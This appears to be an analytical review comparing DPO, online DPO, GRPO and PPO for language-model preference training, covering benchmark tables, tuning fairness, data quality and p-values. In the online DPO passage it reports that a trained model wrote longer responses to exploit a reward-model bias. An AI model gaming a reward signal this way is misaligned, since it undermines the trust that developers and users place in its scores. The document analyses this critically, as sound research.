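The researchers compared DPO with GRPO on mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the correct one, and DPO trained on pairs with one right and one wrong solution. For chat, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses.

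| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
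| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first three columns show accuracy on mathematics problems, and the last two show results on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models. On MATH-500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points and online DPO gained 11.3. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either score.

In mathematics, DPO needed reasonably recent samples, but those up to 100 training steps old worked as well as samples from the latest version of the model. This can make training more efficient, because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues. In chat, using samples up to 100 steps old made training unstable, probably because the 1,000 prompts lasted only 32 steps before repeating.

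Online DPO and GRPO each won on one of the two chat benchmarks in the table. Across both benchmarks and two judges, online DPO was ahead in three of the four comparisons. But these scores probably overstate the improvement. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B online DPO model scored above 60 on AlpacaEval 2, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 43.5. The researchers noticed that the model was writing longer responses to exploit a bias in the reward model.

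GRPO is also an imperfect substitute for PPO. The version in this study had no value model and no clipping, so it was closer to RLOO, which had matched or beaten PPO on summaries. A well-tuned PPO might still have done better than online DPO, but the experiment provides no evidence that reinforcement learning itself has a large advantage.

Online DPO was less simple than standard DPO. With a fixed reference model, its mathematics solutions became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Updating the reference along with the model copy that generated solutions prevented this, so a moving reference helped DPO as well as PPO. Training also sometimes diverged suddenly, and the researchers had to adjust the optimizer to make it more stable.

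The probability of the preferred solutions did not drop substantially, and adding a term meant to prevent such a drop brought no benefit. The shift of probability to unseen responses may therefore be much less of a problem when DPO trains on recent samples.

### Why would fresh samples help?

Fresh samples can bring new information if they are judged by a better source than the original preference data. That source was test cases for programs, an answer-checking program for mathematics, and PaLM 2-L for comparing summaries. Fresh samples also helped in Tang and colleagues' experiment and in the length tasks, even though models trained on the original pairs labeled the new responses. The theories give different explanations for this.

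Song and colleagues blame poor coverage, which in their theory hurts offline DPO more than methods that measure the KL penalty on fresh samples. This fits the finding that offline training improves when the pairs come from a model close to the SFT model. But Lanchantin and colleagues trained offline DPO on pairs from the same model they started training from, and it still did worse than the online version. Good coverage at the start may not be enough, because the policy changes during training.

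Swamy and colleagues' equivalence result holds regardless of coverage, so they need another explanation for online training's advantage. They suggest that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward model can then be learned from relatively few pairs, and online training searches only among policies that are best under such simple rewards, while offline DPO has to search among all possible policies with the same amount of data. If this is right, online training should have little advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

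Huang and colleagues' reward models ranked summaries more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, which supports this account. Tang and colleagues found little relation between how well a policy ranked responses and how good its own responses were, which is harder to reconcile with it.

In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, either PPO or DPO can win. When the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, online DPO can beat both PPO-based RLHF and offline DPO. So even in theory, there is no general reason to expect PPO to stay ahead once DPO has fresh samples.

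These explanations concern the data, the reward and what the models can represent, all of which online DPO can share with PPO. PPO's clipping and value model do not play an important role in any of the explanations.

### How much of PPO's lead remains?

The table compares each reinforcement learning method first with ordinary DPO and then with a version of DPO trained on newer samples. A minus sign means DPO did better.

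| Task | Study | Method | Lead over ordinary DPO | Lead over DPO with newer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model | *REBEL* | PPO | 9 points | 4 to 5 points |
| Summaries, 2.8B model | *REBEL* | PPO | 14 points | 4 to 5 points |
| Dialogue, reward score | Xu and colleagues | PPO | 0.107 | 0.040 |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Lanchantin and colleagues | GRPO | 4.4 points | −0.6 points |
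| Chat, AlpacaEval 2 | Lanchantin and colleagues | GRPO | 22.0 points | −7.9 points |
| Chat, Arena-Hard | Lanchantin and colleagues | GRPO | 16.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Code, CodeContests | Xu and colleagues | PPO | 22.4 points | 19.2 points |
| Code, APPS introductory | Xu and colleagues | PPO | – | 10.2 points |

In summarization and dialogue, PPO kept between a third and half of its lead against iterative DPO. The remaining lead may be smaller than it looks. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' dialogue replies on 100 queries, it preferred PPO's 36 times and iterative DPO's 28 times, a difference too small to show which was better. Iterative DPO also works in separate rounds, so its samples can become much older than PPO's before the next round begins.

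Fresh samples didn't close the gap everywhere. On the safety data, iterative DPO remained far less helpful than PPO. DPO learned only which reply the reward model scored higher, not by how much, while PPO used the scores themselves. Using the scores could be an advantage of the algorithm when a reply has to balance two goals, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Code is the strongest case for PPO, but the iterative DPO runs on APPS weren't fully on-policy. For many problems, none of the model's five programs was correct, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred program. DPO could then reduce its loss on these pairs by learning differences in style between human and model programs that had nothing to do with correctness.

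Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped a mathematics problem for that training step when all the model's solutions were wrong, so DPO never trained the model to imitate a solution it hadn't generated. Their online DPO matched GRPO, while the iterative DPO on APPS fell below its own SFT model. The tasks and models differ too much to conclude that the human-written programs caused the failure, but using those programs makes the APPS result weaker evidence against DPO's loss. PPO's lead of 10 to 19 points on code may come from the algorithm, from fresher data, or from both.

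## Were the later comparisons fair to DPO, and do they hold up elsewhere?

The later comparisons were only partly fair to DPO. Several of the studies that favour PPO tuned it more than DPO, which is a milder version of the problem with the 2023 comparisons. PPO still leads on safety data when the two methods are compared on equal terms, and its leads in programming and summarization are too large to be due to chance. Its lead in general dialogue is much less certain. In a later comparison with ten starting models and three Chinese datasets, neither method was reliably better.

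### How much tuning did each method get?

| Study | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Several batch sizes and three values of β; one learning rate | Four values of β; tests of normalization, batch size and a moving reference; best checkpoint kept |
| Ivison and colleagues | Pilot runs on two datasets | Pilot runs on the same two datasets |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | No search listed | Two learning rates |
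| *Beyond RLHF* | One value of β, one pass through the pairs | Settings mostly from earlier studies |

Ivison and colleagues treated the two methods most evenly, and in their study PPO led by only 0.7 points on average. But uneven tuning doesn't always put PPO ahead, since Ahmadian and colleagues found a tie on summaries.

Xu and colleagues ran DPO with a learning rate of 0.000001 and β = 0.1, the defaults from the original DPO paper. They tried several batch sizes and reported the best result. This is a fair test of DPO with its inventors' recommended settings, but not of DPO at its best. They kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation result, but describe no such selection for DPO.

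Within the range tested, a poor choice of β probably doesn't explain why DPO scored lower than PPO. With the 13B Code Llama on APPS, DPO's average pass@5 was between 12.0% and 12.6% for β from 0.05 to 0.2, compared with 15.1% for PPO at its best. But the tests didn't include 0.01, the value Ivison and colleagues chose for DPO, or vary the learning rate.

The safety data has enough runs to remove most of the unfairness in the main results, which compared a DPO model trained on heavily filtered pairs with a PPO model trained on all the pairs. The table compares DPO and PPO models trained on the same data. Helpfulness is measured relative to a published model, and higher is better.

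| Preference pairs | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety rate | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −1.62 | 71.8% | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| Without pairs of unsafe replies | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs of safe replies | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

In the first row, both methods started from the model with extra fine-tuning on safe replies, and PPO was far ahead on both measures. PPO also did better on both than DPO's most helpful model, shown in the second row. PPO's filtered runs seem to have started from the Alpaca model, which suited the data less well, so those comparisons were unfair to PPO. DPO came out ahead only with the strictest filter, which left PPO's reward model no information about helpfulness.

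### What does DPO gain from tuning?

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned DPO more thoroughly in *SimPO* because they needed a strong baseline for their own method. They warned that earlier researchers may have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported weak baselines. In preliminary runs, they tried three batch sizes and one to three passes through the data. They then searched four learning rates for every method and, for DPO, three values of β, which gave DPO twelve combinations.

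Their new method, SimPO, also learns from fixed preference pairs. It drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ((β / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β / |y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is the margin by which the preferred response should win.

Meng and colleagues tested the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo responses. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length. "Base" models were fine-tuned only on public data before preference training, and "Instruct" models were the developers' finished chat models.

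| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

They also tested seven other alternatives to DPO, including IPO, on all four models. The alternative beat the tuned DPO in only three of those 28 comparisons. This fits their suspicion about weak baselines, but they don't report how DPO scored before tuning, so we don't know how much tuning helped.

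SimPO used a different loss on the same pairs and beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, though some of that lead may come from tuning, since SimPO's search covered 48 combinations of settings. In the Tülu 2 experiments, PPO's average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points. The models and data differ too much to compare these leads directly, and Meng and colleagues left the comparison with PPO to future work. But beating DPO doesn't make PPO better than every method that learns from fixed pairs.

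Whether tuning counts as good also depends on the benchmark. DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 40.3% but lowered its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 68.7% to 49.8%. Ivison and colleagues, who averaged scores for reasoning, coding and four other skills, might have judged the same model a failure.

These results cast doubt on the 2023 claim that DPO needs "virtually no tuning". *SimPER* (2025) also describes DPO-style losses as needing extensive tuning, although it is promoting a competing method that has no settings to tune. DPO can work with default settings and still perform well below its best.

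### What does DPO gain from better data?

Better preference pairs can improve DPO by more than the gap that many studies report between PPO and DPO. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT model of Tülu 3 and collected five responses to each prompt. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked the responses. The researchers then trained the SFT model with DPO, using the worst response as the rejected one and varying the quality of the preferred one.

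| Preferred response | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| High | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Best | 36.5% | 20.9% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7%. Varying the rejected response while keeping the best response as the preferred one made much less difference, with scores from 33.6% to 36.5% on UltraFeedback.

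Pan and colleagues also derived the policy that minimizes DPO's loss when preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, p⁺ and p⁻:

π(y|x) ∝ [p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

If a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones and β is 0.1, its weight relative to the reference model grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A response that rarely appears among the preferred ones gets no such boost, however good it is. DPO therefore depends heavily on whether the data contain good responses.

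Much of the gain may come from copying. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the SFT model directly on the best responses, and it reached 35.8% on UltraFeedback. A version of DPO that used the same preferred responses and took its rejected ones from the current model reached 37.6%.

This seems to conflict with the Tülu 2 experiments, where DPO did equally well with preferred responses from strong and weak models, but the measures differ. Pan and colleagues found that raising the quality of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback from low to best improved scores on the tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following by only 1 to 3 points. They also picked responses by reward score rather than by which model wrote them.

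The experiment suggests a fairer comparison with PPO. Ivison and colleagues used a 70B reward model for PPO but trained DPO on the original labels. They could have used that reward model to choose DPO's pairs, which would have given DPO some of the same information without training it on fresh samples. Pan and colleagues ran no PPO models, so their study can't show which method would gain more from better data. PPO's reward model is also trained on preference pairs, so better data might improve it too.

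### Could the dialogue result be chance?

In general dialogue, GPT-4 compared PPO's and DPO's replies to 100 queries. It preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, and the other 28 were ties. If GPT-4 had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time, or nearly 20% by an exact calculation. Researchers usually want this probability, the p-value, to be below 5% before they rule out chance.

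The table shows the same test for all four direct comparisons, excluding ties. For the human ratings, the test treats the published figures as 100 independent verdicts.

| Comparison | PPO preferred | DPO preferred | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO, GPT-4 | 42 | 30 | 0.16 |
| PPO and iterative DPO, GPT-4 | 36 | 28 | 0.32 |
| PPO and DPO, humans | 45 | 29 | 0.06 |
| PPO and iterative DPO, humans | 38 | 33 | 0.55 |

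The human figures are harder to test because four people judged each pair, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the ratings. If the figures are percentages of 400 independent ratings, PPO's lead over ordinary DPO is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). But four ratings of the same two replies aren't independent, so the right p-value is between that figure and 0.06. PPO's lead over iterative DPO could easily be chance even with 400 independent ratings (p = 0.24), although Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO outperformed both versions of DPO.

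GPT-4 also compared each method with fixed baselines, as in the 2023 experiments. It favored PPO's replies over the dataset's preferred replies in 57 of 100 cases, and DPO's in 55. Against the SFT model, PPO won 58 cases and DPO won 53. Differences of two and five cases are too small to show which method is better.

None of this shows that DPO was as good as PPO. With only 72 decisive verdicts, a method that truly wins 58% of the time would usually fail to reach p = 0.05. PPO's higher average score from a separate reward model is better evidence for it in dialogue.

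In the 2023 human study, raters preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 judgments. That gives p = 0.01 if all the judgments were independent, but they weren't fully independent, because some raters judged the same summaries and each rater made many judgments.

- Two people who saw the same pair agreed 65% of the time, when about 51% would be expected by chance. If two people had judged every pair, p would rise to about 0.02.
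- Each of the 24 raters made about 11 of these judgments. If one person's judgments had a correlation of just 0.1, because some people like short summaries, for example, the study would contain only half as much information and p would be about 0.06.

So the human evidence for DPO on summaries in 2023 is about as strong as the evidence for PPO on dialogue in 2024. Both deserve some weight, but neither would settle the question alone.

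Sampling error does not plausibly explain PPO's largest leads. On CodeContests, PPO solved about 37 of 165 problems and DPO solved none. In *Beyond RLHF*, PPO led by 25 points with the 2.8B model, about nine times the standard error for 600 summaries. These calculations account only for the choice of test examples, not for differences between training runs or a judge that consistently favours one kind of answer.

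### Longer answers and biased judges

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra length adds nothing. Suppose two methods produce equally good answers, but one method's answers are twice as long, which makes the judge 1.5 times as likely to choose the longer answer as the shorter one. The method with longer answers would win 60% of comparisons, slightly more than PPO's 58% in the dialogue test. Judging more examples wouldn't remove this bias, since it affects every comparison in the same direction.

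Training on a reward model can make length bias worse. If labellers slightly preferred longer replies, the reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores, PPO trains the policy to write more, and a judge with the same bias then rates the results higher. DPO can learn the same bias directly from the preference pairs.

AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate for this reason, and the correction can reverse a ranking. Meng and colleagues tested seven alternatives to DPO, including CPO, whose models produce unusually long answers. With Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO's raw win rate was 28.8% and DPO's was 24.9%. After the correction, DPO led 26.8% to 23.8%. On Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, CPO scored 22.6% and DPO 16.3% with the same model.

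In the dialogue comparison between PPO and DPO, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful. Swapping the order of the responses deals with position bias but not length bias, and they report no response lengths. Some of PPO's lead could therefore come from longer responses.

Length bias can also favour DPO. In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama-7B dialogue runs, PPO's replies were very short and probably not useful, but a judge biased towards longer replies would still have exaggerated DPO's lead.

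GPT-4 was a usable but noisy substitute for human judges. In the comparison of PPO with DPO, its verdict matched the human one 60% of the time, whereas about 35% agreement would be expected by chance with three possible verdicts. This agreement doesn't guarantee that both were judging quality, because people can share GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

### Comparisons at different KL distances

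A comparison can mislead even with a fair judge if one model has moved further from the SFT model than the other. If the SFT model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest average reward possible is 4 standard deviations above the SFT model's average at a KL divergence of 8, and 8 standard deviations above it at a KL divergence of 32. Two perfect runs of the same algorithm could therefore look like a weak method and a strong one because they used different KL penalties.

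Moving further from the reference model doesn't always help, since the extra reward may come from exploiting errors in the reward model. Comparing the methods at unequal distances can therefore favour either one.

Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for both methods, but this didn't put them under the same constraint, because PPO's moving reference weakened its penalty over time while ordinary DPO's reference stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues report no KL distances, so readers can't correct for the difference. The moving reference barely changed PPO's dialogue score, so the problem is more serious for the code results.

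On summarization, correcting for distance from the reference model would probably help PPO, because the 2.8B DPO model in *REBEL* needed more than twice PPO's KL divergence to match PPO's reward.

Using the same β for both methods may also handicap one of them. With Mistral 7B Base, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score even though the model moved further from its reference model. They suspect that staying close to a weak starting model doesn't help. In other settings, a larger β worked better. A fairer test would run both methods at several values of β and compare the resulting curves, as Rafailov and colleagues did for film reviews.

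### Ten starting models in Chinese

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide a useful independent test in *TaP*, because they had no stake in whether PPO or DPO won. They built a Chinese preference dataset and used both methods to show that it was good training data. They fine-tuned five base models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each once on existing public data and once on their own, which gave ten starting models.

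Each starting model was then trained with PPO and with DPO on three preference datasets. Huozi-RLHF has about 17,000 human-labelled pairs, Chinese-DPO-Pairs has about 11,000 pairs labelled by AI, and the new TaP dataset has about 262,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 separately scored the responses on the Chinese benchmark AlignBench out of 10.

| Preference data | PPO ahead, GPT-4o | PPO's average lead, GPT-4o | PPO ahead, DeepSeek-V3 | PPO's average lead, DeepSeek-V3 |
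|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huozi-RLHF | 4 of 10 | −0.10 | 7 of 10 | +0.08 |
| Chinese-DPO-Pairs | 3 of 10 | −0.24 | 5 of 10 | +0.01 |
| TaP | 5 of 10 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | −0.05 |

GPT-4o scored PPO higher in 12 of the 30 comparisons, and DeepSeek-V3 scored it higher in 14. If PPO were generally better for chat, it should have won clearly more than half.

The judges disagreed about which method was better in 10 of the 30 cases. The disagreement was even starker on MT-Bench-zh, a Chinese version of a conversation benchmark. For models trained on the TaP dataset, GPT-4o scored DPO higher for eight of the ten starting models, while DeepSeek-V3 scored PPO higher for eight. A study with only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion either way. (The researchers used MT-Bench-zh for validation, so their choice of settings may have affected these scores.)

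The choice of data again mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When GPT-4o graded the answers, moving from Huozi-RLHF to the TaP dataset raised the average AlignBench score by 0.49 for DPO and 0.58 for PPO. Changing the algorithm on the same data moved the score by at most 0.24.

PPO did produce the best single model according to both judges. Starting from the 14B Qwen model fine-tuned on TaP data, it scored 7.27 with GPT-4o and 6.67 with DeepSeek-V3, while DPO scored 7.17 and 6.52. These differences are small and could easily be noise, but they fit the view that PPO's best results can be slightly better than DPO's when the data and starting model are good.

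The mixed results in Chinese match those in *MA-RLHF* and *RewardBench 2*, where PPO had no general advantage over DPO either.

### What developers chose, and how later papers cite the results

Xu and colleagues began by saying that successful products such as ChatGPT and Claude came from PPO, even though DPO often led academic benchmarks. The products' success is poor evidence for PPO, because their developers may also have had better data, larger models and more time for tuning.

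DPO's popularity is weak evidence of its quality, since Meng and colleagues attribute it to simplicity and stability. *Tulu 3* provides a more direct reason to favour DPO, since its lightly tuned PPO took far more machine time and scored slightly lower. That result supports DPO as a practical choice, but it doesn't show that DPO would outperform PPO if both were tuned thoroughly.

Some developers have since moved from PPO to GRPO. Mistral used it in *Magistral* and NVIDIA in *Nemotron-Cascade*, and many of the rewards came from checking answers or running tests. Their choice fits the evidence that fresh samples and reliable rewards are useful, but it doesn't show that PPO is better than DPO, since GRPO drops PPO's value model.

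Later papers can overstate how settled the 2024 results are. Pan and colleagues write that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, citing three sources, including Ivison and colleagues. But Ivison and colleagues' Tülu 2 experiments don't support that claim, because the best and worst of the five shared datasets differed by 6.3 points for both methods. The other two sources may support it.

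They also cite Xu and colleagues for the finding that a mismatch between the data and the starting model hurts DPO more than PPO. The paper does conclude this, but its evidence is uneven. The APPS test isn't a fair comparison, because PPO used no preference pairs there. On the safety data, PPO's safety rate was already 99.5% with the poorly matched starting model, so a better-matched one could hardly raise it. Helpfulness had more room to improve, and the better-matched model helped both methods about equally, raising PPO's score by 2.8 points and DPO's by 2.6.
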